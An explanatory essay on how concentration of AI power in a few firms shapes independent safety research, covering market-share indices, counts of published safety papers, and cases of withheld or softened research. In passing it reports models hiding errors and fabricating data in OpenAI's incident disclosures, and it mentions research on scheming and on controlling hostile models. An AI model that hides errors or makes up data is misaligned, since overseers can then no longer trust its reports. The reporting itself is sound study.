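# Concentration of AI power in a few large firms and its effect on independent safety research

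## The firms, the research and the ways one can affect the other

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They also control much of what outsiders need to study those models: access to them, computing power, money and jobs. AI safety researchers study what harm such models might do and how to prevent it. Some work inside the companies, and others work in universities, non-profit groups and government bodies. The worry about concentrated power is that the companies can shape the research of both groups through what they permit, pay for, publish and reward.

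### The frontier developers and the people who study their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. No official list exists, but a reasonable one for late 2026 is the five companies for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic (maker of Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX bought for $250 billion, according to James's *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (2026).

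All five are American. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release many of their models as "open weights", meaning that anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run it without the developer's permission. Open models trail the most capable closed models by roughly four months, on the capability measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag matters because researchers can fall back on an open model when a company refuses access to a closed one.

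An outside researcher with a paid account can start to study some safety questions, such as whether a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it, or whether it could guide a person with no laboratory training through making a pathogen. It is harder for an outsider to study whether a model trained to stop deceiving its users has become honest or just harder to catch. That usually requires access to the training process, or at least to the model's internal workings, and for a closed model only the developer can provide it.

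Independent safety research here means research on the risks of an AI model in which the model's developer does not control the questions, methods or publication. Four organisations outside the companies come up repeatedly. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, builds open tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release.

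### How concentrated the industry is

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of an input such as computing power. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring market shares gives large firms disproportionate weight in the index. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". Five equal firms score 2,000, which is above that threshold, and six score 1,667, which is below it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this conversion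 to compare layers of the industry.

Take paid model access, where businesses call a model from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's annual review of business spending on AI, gives Anthropic 55 percent of that spending in September 2026, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. The calculation is

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

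and whoever shares the remaining 5 percent can add at most 25 points. The result is more than twice the threshold, and corresponds to about two and a half equal firms. A year earlier the three shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent, which gives at least 2,770. By this measure the market became a good deal more concentrated in twelve months.

There is some reason to doubt the exact figure, because Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. Its report is based on a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, in the Chinese outlet National Business Daily. An earlier survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture firm that invests in OpenAI, put OpenAI first with about 56 percent of spending. That survey covered 100 executives, according to The Decoder. Each firm's survey therefore ranked a company it invests in first. Both sets of numbers still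 indicate a highly concentrated market, since a 56 percent share alone adds 3,136 (56²) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Other definitions of the market give quite different results. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* covers worldwide revenue from consumers as well as businesses. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the market for running language models over three years. Akimitsu counts usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of models.

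| What the index covers | Date | Largest firm's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model APIs (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 55% | about 4,070 |
| Model services (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | early 2026 | 34% (OpenAI) | 2,086 |
| Model revenue worldwide (Counterpoint Research) | early 2026 | 31% | about 2,075 |
| Usage on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 |

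(The first and third figures are calculations from the published shares.)

Much of the spread comes from whether the estimates measure spending or usage. By Akimitsu's count, roughly two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026 went to open-weight models from China, which are cheap. In Menlo Ventures' figures, open models of all kinds accounted for only 4 percent of business spending but 19 percent of business usage. The trend also depends on the market and the period. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* traces a fall from 4,558 in early 2023, when OpenAI had little competition, to 2,086 now, which it calls "moderately concentrated" under the looser threshold of the 2010 merger guidelines. Under the current threshold, 2,086 is highly concentrated.

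Computing power shows a similar split between those who own it and those who use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Of the frontier developers, only Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies, including Google, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Five developers may therefore amount to fewer than five separate centres of power. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) concludes from its map of ties between AI organisations that suppliers of a scarce input gain power over those who depend on it, and can set the terms of access when there are few of them. Such a map cannot show whether a cloud company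 has ever used these ties to influence a customer's safety research.

Companies now make almost all notable AI models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 87 came from industry alone and one from academia alone. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, on criteria such as technical advance and citations, so the list does not cover every model. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises a study by the economists Korinek and Vipra, who expected this market to concentrate because computing power and data are expensive. These costs also keep universities out of the market.

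The largest AI companies have far more money than outside safety researchers. According to James, OpenAI raised $120 billion in a funding round in early 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in another that spring. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for the year, or some $137 million a day. METR announced in October 2024 that donors to the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund, would give it about $17 million, which would cover three hours of OpenAI's computing. The £100 million that the British government first allocated in 2023 to the team that became the AI Security Institute would cover about a day. The comparison is a little unfair, since roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers and testing a model costs far less than training one, but research groups and companies do compete for the same people.

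### Four lines of independence

Independence is easier to judge in parts, and four questions cover most of it. Each question is about one way a company can affect research.

1. Who pays? A company can fund researchers whose honest work already suits it, which tilts the field without changing what any of them finds (industrial selection).
2. Who grants access? A company can refuse an outsider a model, close the outsider's account, or write terms of use that turn the test itself into a breach of contract.
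3. Who decides on publication? A company can hold back an employee's paper through pre-publication review, its internal check before release, or cut passages from an outsider's report under a redaction right.
4. Who employs? A company can dismiss a researcher who raises concerns, or have a departing one sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it.

Researchers often depend on a company in some ways but not in others. A doctoral student on a public grant who tests a model through a paid account depends on the company only for access. An embedded evaluator, someone from an outside organisation who examines a company's models and processes from the inside, has a separate employer but may have to give the company a right to redact in return for access. A company's own safety researcher depends on it in all four ways, but may also be the only one of the three who can study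 an internal-only model, one that the company uses itself but has not released. More access tends to come with less freedom to publish, and readers of a study have to ask which of the two mattered more for its finding.

Tenure and public money do not help much with the second question. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities' authority rests on their ability to judge knowledge independently of political and commercial power, and that closed models weaken it because academics struggle to examine, reproduce or contest them. Disclosure figures partly support this argument. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, which Stanford HAI notes limits outside checks on safety claims.

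Firms can also influence research indirectly, across the whole field. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, a short essay from early 2024, Myers West argues that a few firms have for over a decade set the career incentives in AI research, what earns prestige at its conferences and what counts as leading work. If so, a researcher with no tie to any company could still choose questions the companies find interesting. The essay gives no data for this claim, which is difficult to test because the companies may simply have been interested in the important questions.

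### Corporate control and concentration are different claims

People often merge two complaints about this subject. The first is about corporate control, since any company may suppress findings that embarrass it. Even with fifty competitors, a drug maker can bury a failed trial, and an AI company could dismiss an inconvenient researcher. The second is about concentration. Because there are few AI companies, a researcher has few other employers, funders or models to turn to, so suppression does more harm and works better.

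If corporate control is the whole problem, better contracts and whistleblower law address it, and adding more companies would achieve little. If concentration makes the problem worse, researchers also need other places to work.

The HHI is a poor guide to which is right. Akimitsu reviews economists' warnings against inferring market power directly from an index, and argues that a concentration figure is informative only if the market's boundary is drawn where substitution becomes hard. Claude and Gemini may be substitutes for a business that wants a chatbot, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether Claude deceives its users. For that researcher, Anthropic is a monopolist over access to Claude however many rivals it has. This is corporate control, and no amount of competition would remove it. The number of suppliers does matter to a researcher with a more general question, such as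 whether a particular training method produces deception, because that researcher can move to an open model. Their position is less bleak than one would infer from the spending figures, since usable open models exist and, as Epoch AI points out, a lot of AI computing power still goes to users other than the top frontier developers. None of the indices above covers jobs studying frontier models from the inside, which is probably the market that matters most to an individual.

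Several kinds of evidence could help separate the effects of concentration from those of corporate control. If researchers who leave a company in a dispute soon find comparable posts and publish the disputed work, concentration has added little to their trouble. It has added a lot if they leave the field or if rival companies turn them away too. Corporate control would lead researchers to stay quiet about the company that pays or employs them, while concentration would lead them to stay quiet about the other four as well, since any of those might be their next employer. Restrictive contract terms at one company are a nuisance, but the same terms at all five would prevent researchers from getting better terms elsewhere. Identical terms are weaker evidence than they look, however, because they might also come from lawyers copying each other. Comparisons over time would also help, provided the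 concentration index tracks the alternatives open to researchers rather than what businesses spend.

### The case that concentration helps safety

There is a serious argument that having a few large firms is good for safety research, because they pay for much of it and some of it needs their scale. Studying how a dangerous tendency develops as training grows requires training large models, probably several times. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. All but one of the five probably had about that much computing power or more at the end of 2025. No university is close, and even Chesterman and Loy, who want them to act as a counterweight to private interests, agree that universities cannot compete at the frontier. In a market of fifty small developers with thin profits, such experiments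 might have no funder.

The firms also hold material that nobody else has: records of how people misuse models, the history of failed training runs, and unreleased models. Outside researchers may wait months for access to part of this material, which employees can use right away.

Five companies can agree on a precaution more easily than fifty, and a government can inspect them more easily. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gave this intuition a formal basis in a 2013 model where teams compete to build a powerful AI first and can gain speed by skimping on safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, because each has more reason to cut corners. But danger in the model also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which weakens the case for concentration, since a handful of firms that watch one another closely and hire from one another are likely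 to have that knowledge. A small group of companies can also more easily settle on the same restrictive terms for researchers, or press a government together. Korinek and Vipra warn of regulatory capture, in which, according to Economic Policy's summary, monopolies are powerful enough to steer regulation to their own benefit.

The argument about coordination could support either side. The argument about money and data seems largely right, and it is a reason against any remedy that would reduce safety researchers' funding or access to the models. But it does not justify letting the company that funds the work, or supplies the data, decide whether the results are published.

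## Finding out what company laboratories publish and withhold

Outsiders cannot read the papers a company withholds, but they can count the ones it publishes and look for missing topics. They can also use leaked documents and employees' accounts of what happened to particular pieces of work. Counts cover much more research but do not show why a topic is missing. Leaks and employees' accounts can, though only for a few cases, and they often come from people who are unhappy with the company.

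### Counting papers from the outside

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues counted generative AI papers by organisation and topic, and compared the totals for five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave a total of 9,439 papers.

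They then divided each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of the citations. To find the safety papers, they searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", and had an OpenAI language model check the results, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also put each of these into one of eight categories:

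- testing and evaluation
- alignment (making a model behave as people intend)
- ethics and bias
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- risks after deployment

The totals for all generative AI research, adjusted for authorship, are as follows.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
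| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The companies wrote 30 percent of the papers and received 60 percent of the citations. Safety made up about a sixth of the companies' output and an eighth of the universities', based on adjusted counts of 255 safety papers with company authors and 438 with university authors. Before the adjustment, the counts were 383 and 795. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The companies' most cited work was on alignment and testing, whereas research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

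A few papers account for so much of the citation totals that omitting one can change a total substantially. The dataset lacks the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters.

For the paper's main finding, on systems already in use, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for terms from eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. They found 67 company papers (4 percent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 percent of the universities' output). Companies had 8 papers on misinformation, and universities had 53. On behavioural matters such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), companies had 6 papers and universities 16, and none of these papers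 dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The gap was much smaller on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, with 24 company papers and 28 university papers. Customers notice these errors, so companies have a commercial reason to study them.

The gap between 4 and 6 percent is small, and both figures are probably too low. The medical search, for example, covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients or diagnosis. Universities also have less opportunity than companies to do such research, because they lack the usage logs it needs. Strauss and colleagues attribute the low figures to both commercial incentives and a research culture preoccupied with existential risk. Counting papers cannot show how much each contributes, and a reader who thinks that catastrophic risks from future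 models matter most could take the same figures as a sign of sensible priorities.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides an earlier, narrower count as a baseline. It found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, including only technical research on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted the papers by hand and used a language model as a check.

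| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms (small models made to misbehave for study) | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
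| Controlling models that may be hostile | 0 |

The largest category is also among the most commercially useful, because training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues considered how research on each topic could help companies improve their reputation, comply with regulation and build better products. They expected research on model organisms, safety by design and interactions between AI systems to progress slowly without outside funding.

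The difference between 80 papers in one count and 383 in the other doesn't measure growth, because the counts cover different companies and years and define safety differently. They also assign papers to companies differently. If a paper has ten authors, and the first author and two others work at OpenAI, Delaney and colleagues would count it as one OpenAI paper, because they go by the first author or by publication on the company's website. Strauss and colleagues would count it as 0.3 of a paper. Only the count by Strauss and colleagues can help show whether companies neglect systems already in use, because Delaney and colleagues excluded research on deployed systems.

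### What a count cannot show

The main omission from any such count is unpublished work, which Delaney and colleagues name as a potentially significant limitation of their own count. A company with no papers on a topic may never have studied it, or may have studied it and not published the results.

Publication trends are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may be holding research back for competitive reasons. But in their data, output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbots to protect from competitors, so secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation.

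Companies also decide what appears on the websites where researchers collect publications. In November 2026, OpenAI's publications page listed both a test of how well AI agents handle everyday laboratory science and a project that found and patched 948 flaws in the Linux operating system. Anyone counting safety research has to decide whether to include such posts. Strauss and colleagues included research blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic but left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model.

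Finally, counting published papers cannot show what an internal reviewer removed from them or what a company cut from an outside evaluator's report, so evidence of those cuts has to come from inside the company.

### Research that stays inside

Companies can distort the scientific record without faking anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways they can do this. Three involve a company's own studies: burying inconvenient findings, publishing selectively, and designing studies to favour one answer. Most of the paper's examples come from social media, where more internal documents have leaked than in AI.

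Burying is the hardest of these to detect. Meta's research on child safety is one of the better documented cases, because four of its employees gave internal documents to the US Congress. Staff had worried since at least 2017 that children were lying about their ages to use virtual-reality products meant for older people. The four allege that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data that might cause regulatory trouble. Meta says any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors, which is a good reason to delete records about identifiable children but a poor one to withhold the number of children harmed.

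Other Meta research shows why outsiders cannot simply repeat the work. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, against 3.3 percent for other teenagers. In a current collaboration with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes research transparency, four outside laboratories will receive data on teenage users but may not ask what content those users saw, so they could not detect this difference.

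Bak-Coleman and colleagues believe such leaks point to a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may be right, but the leaks alone do not show this, since people who leak documents presumably choose the worst ones.

At OpenAI the disputes have mostly been about economics. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what his team could publish. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic harms, and that at least one other team member had left. OpenAI defended the team's work.

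Jasmine Sun reported more allegations in the New York Times in 2026. Anonymous sources told her that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who joined OpenAI in 2024, had stopped or sidelined five studies. Saunders lists their subjects in *AI Politics 13*: AI's environmental effects, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between urban and rural use, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders points out that Lehane did not deny that some kinds of research had lost priority.

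That answer supports the general allegation but confirms none of the five cases. Dropping a study is also different from hiding its result, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how far most of the five studies had progressed. None of them concerned dangerous behaviour by models, so they are indirect evidence about safety research.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had a milder complaint when he left the company in October 2024. His team studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff elsewhere. Brundage wanted more time and freedom to work on questions that affect the whole industry. He thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become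 too restrictive for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision. Brundage did not accuse the company of suppressing a particular finding, but his departure suggests that ordinary pre-publication review can lead a researcher to leave even if he accepts the need for it.

### Papers that change in review

Google's "sensitive topics" review is unusual because reporters could compare drafts with published papers. Reuters described the review in December 2020, in a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Under the new procedure, which staff said began that June, it also told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. These included bias in Google's own services, face analysis, the oil industry, China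 and content recommendation systems.

Reuters found that in at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A draft of one paper, about recommendation systems such as YouTube's, raised concerns that they could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The published paper says the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the authors removed all references to Google products. It also does not credit Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters could not establish, so a count of papers by authors' employers might not attribute it to Google.

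Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. The authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Google published the technical finding, but the authors removed a discussion of how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. In a third paper, on translation, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

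Google declined to comment on the report. Earlier that month, after the researcher Timnit Gebru left in a dispute over a different paper, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said that Google supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process. He said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Reuters could document only three altered papers, which would be a small share of 200, but there may have been more.

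Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who said that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the transformer papers, the Google research behind modern language models (extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

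Most of this concerns trade secrets. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a claim more relevant to safety, that DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and still published hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. Like Dean's figure, this total does not address a complaint about which papers DeepMind did not publish.

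Safety documentation has also arrived late. Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published its model card, a six-page account of the model's abilities and tests, three weeks later. British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust. According to Fortune (2025), they complained that the card lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind defended its practice.

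Strict publication rules may make it harder for a company to attract and keep staff. DeepMind now adds about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from about 12, according to figures from Zeki that Fortune (2026) reported. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, although they can show only that the rules and the decline coincided. Of those who left in the past year, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so most still work under a frontier developer's publication rules. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes growing frustration in DeepMind's London office over legally binding limits on what staff may say.

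A company can also publish selectively without editing any paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study by Facebook employees that reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts, but they know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. If a company tries ten measures and publishes only the one that appeared to work, a reader cannot tell whether that measure worked or the result was due to chance.

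### Studies that favour one answer

Design bias can affect even a study that a company publishes in full. The threshold for statistical significance is a simple example. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant if p is below 0.05. But someone who tests many outcomes will get some low p-values by chance. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

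1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Researchers therefore adjust p-values upwards when they test many outcomes, and often call the adjusted figure a q-value.

Meta worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election in which some people stopped using its platform. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 percent in that group. The p-value was 0.015 before adjustment for multiple tests, and the adjusted value was q = 0.076. A standard correction would raise the smallest of five p-values by roughly the same factor. The study did not count the effect as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this treatment of the result with the thresholds in Meta's research on the benefits of its products.

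| Standard | Value compared | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's study of benefits to well-being | p = 0.015 | 0.1 | significant |
| Meta's studies of benefits to voter turnout | p = 0.015 | 0.05 | significant |
| The 2020 election study | q = 0.076 | 0.05 | not significant |

Even the adjusted value would have passed the 0.1 threshold. The election researchers were right to correct for multiple tests, and nothing here proves that Meta chose the thresholds to get these results. But a reader who compares the published conclusions would think the evidence for benefits is stronger than the evidence for harms, when part of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Setting one standard for both before anyone sees the data would fix this.

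Advance plans do not always prevent bias, however. The same collaboration had publicly registered its hypotheses and analyses, but Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content during the study period. Reviewers did not know about these measures when they assessed the work. A study's length can also bias its results. If polarisation or depression builds up over years on a platform, a break of a few weeks may not reverse it, so an experiment based on such a break will tend to find little harm.

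AI developers face similar choices when they test a model. They decide how many attempts it gets at a dangerous task, how long the test lasts and what score counts as a warning.

### Good reasons to withhold, and bad news that companies published

Some safety research should stay private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how a safeguard works may help people who want to defeat it. Some work on attacks is also risky to publish, but work on interpreting a model's internals is relatively safe. Research that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help a competitor or a foreign government. Other work stays unpublished because nobody wanted to write the paper.

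Companies have also published findings that embarrassed them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, including hiding errors and making up data (The Irish Times, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*, 2026). OpenAI said it did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Moon, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, 2026). It also set out how it will report later incidents (Constantin, *Not solved*, 2026). This commitment may prove more valuable than the six cases, because outsiders can hold the company to it if an unreported incident comes to light.

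OpenAI also worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies of how ChatGPT use affects people's emotions, a topic close to those that Strauss and colleagues found neglected. One study analysed real use of the product, and the other was a randomised trial. The researchers found that the behaviour of both the model and its users can influence social and emotional outcomes.

Anthropic has published research in which people let Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. In another Anthropic study, junior engineers who used its coding tool did not finish tasks much faster and understood the work less well. Saunders, who describes both studies, thinks Anthropic publishes more uncomfortable findings than OpenAI does, but notes that Anthropic built its brand partly by publishing bad results.

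These cases show that companies sometimes publish bad news, but not how much of it they withhold, since each company chose what to release.

### Telling protective secrecy from self-serving secrecy

Drafts are the most useful evidence because they show what the company removed. A reviewer worried about misuse will cut the steps an attacker could follow and leave the conclusion alone. But the conclusion of Google's recommendation paper changed from a warning about polarisation to a statement of what the technology could do well. Google also cut a discussion of privacy law from its paper on leaked training data, which is hard to defend as protective because that discussion would not help an attacker.

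Drafts rarely leak, so it also helps to know who asked for the change. A request from a security or biology specialist is more likely to be about danger than one from public relations or a lobbyist. A lawyer's request is harder to classify, because lawyers handle both privacy duties and the risk of being sued.

A rule that protects trade secrets should hold back good results as well as bad ones. DeepMind's six-month delay on strategic papers appears to do this, since a breakthrough would have to wait too. Blocking a paper because it makes Gemini look weak would hold back only bad results. DeepMind also reportedly blocked work on OpenAI's weaknesses, which doesn't clearly fit either pattern. It might have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix a flaw, or just to avoid a quarrel.

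A developer that withholds a dangerous finding from the public can still share it with a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and can set a date for reviewing whether the danger has passed. If it will not show the finding to anyone without a commercial stake, the security argument for withholding it is much weaker. Advice not to collect the data at all is even more worrying, because it leaves no finding for a regulator or later researcher to request.

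Trade secrets remain difficult because a company can have an honest commercial reason to withhold something the public needs to know. Often it can disclose what the public needs without revealing the secret. For example, a developer can report that a training method made its model more deceptive, and how it measured this, without publishing how to build the model.

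## Testing whether company money steers research

Companies can also influence other people's research by funding it. The simplest test is to check whether company-funded studies differ from other studies in their topics, conclusions or citations. Medical researchers have run this test many times. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) summarises reviews of clinical research which found that company-sponsored studies were more likely to favour the sponsor, although their methods were at least as good as those of independent studies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies with no industry funding.

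Such a gap does not show that the money caused it, because a company may choose researchers who were already more productive or already held views it liked. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites an older finding that academics with industry funding publish more and can study newer topics. The money could have helped them, or companies could have picked the most capable people.

One way to tell these apart is to follow the same researchers over time. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing authors' work before and after they join a company, and the same design would suit grants. The estimated effect of the money is then

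(funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)

In an invented example, 30 percent of a group's papers dealt with harms before a company funded it and 20 percent afterwards, while for similar researchers without company money the share fell from 28 to 24 percent. The estimated effect of the funding is (20 − 30) − (24 − 28) = −6 percentage points. Lasting differences in talent cancel out because the calculation compares each group with its own past. Researchers who sought company money because they already planned to change topic would still distort the result. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost would remove much of this distortion, but the company would have to release the applicants' scores.

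### Company-funded AI papers get more citations

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compared about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, focusing on 2018 to 2022. It sorted the papers by the funders named in their acknowledgements.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
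| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with public or non-profit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 and 2 percent in the other groups. These percentages are harder to interpret because they match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. If they were calculated that way, a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

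The paper's other two headline findings are weaker than its title suggests. Company-funded papers did cite each other more than average, by about 2 percentage points, but this tendency was even stronger in the other groups. Company-funded papers also cited newer work, but only by about three months on average. The paper also overstates the link between funding and citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and conclude that funding type explains 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8 percent.

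The comparison does not control for how good the researchers were before they got the money. It also mixes different kinds of paper, such as the one that introduced PyTorch, Meta's machine learning library, which many researchers cite because they use the software. A paper by a company's own staff may count as unfunded, since employees often have no grant to acknowledge. Most importantly for safety research, citation counts do not measure what a paper found. A study that uncovers deception in a model could have the same count as a study that finds none. The citation gap suggests that company-funded work gets more attention, but it does not show whether that work is more favorable to the companies.

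### Ties that papers do not mention

Acknowledgements miss much company money, so other researchers have looked at CVs and public lists of grants. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be established, 19 (58 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Including past jobs at these companies and funding from them during graduate study raised the figure to 32 of 33.

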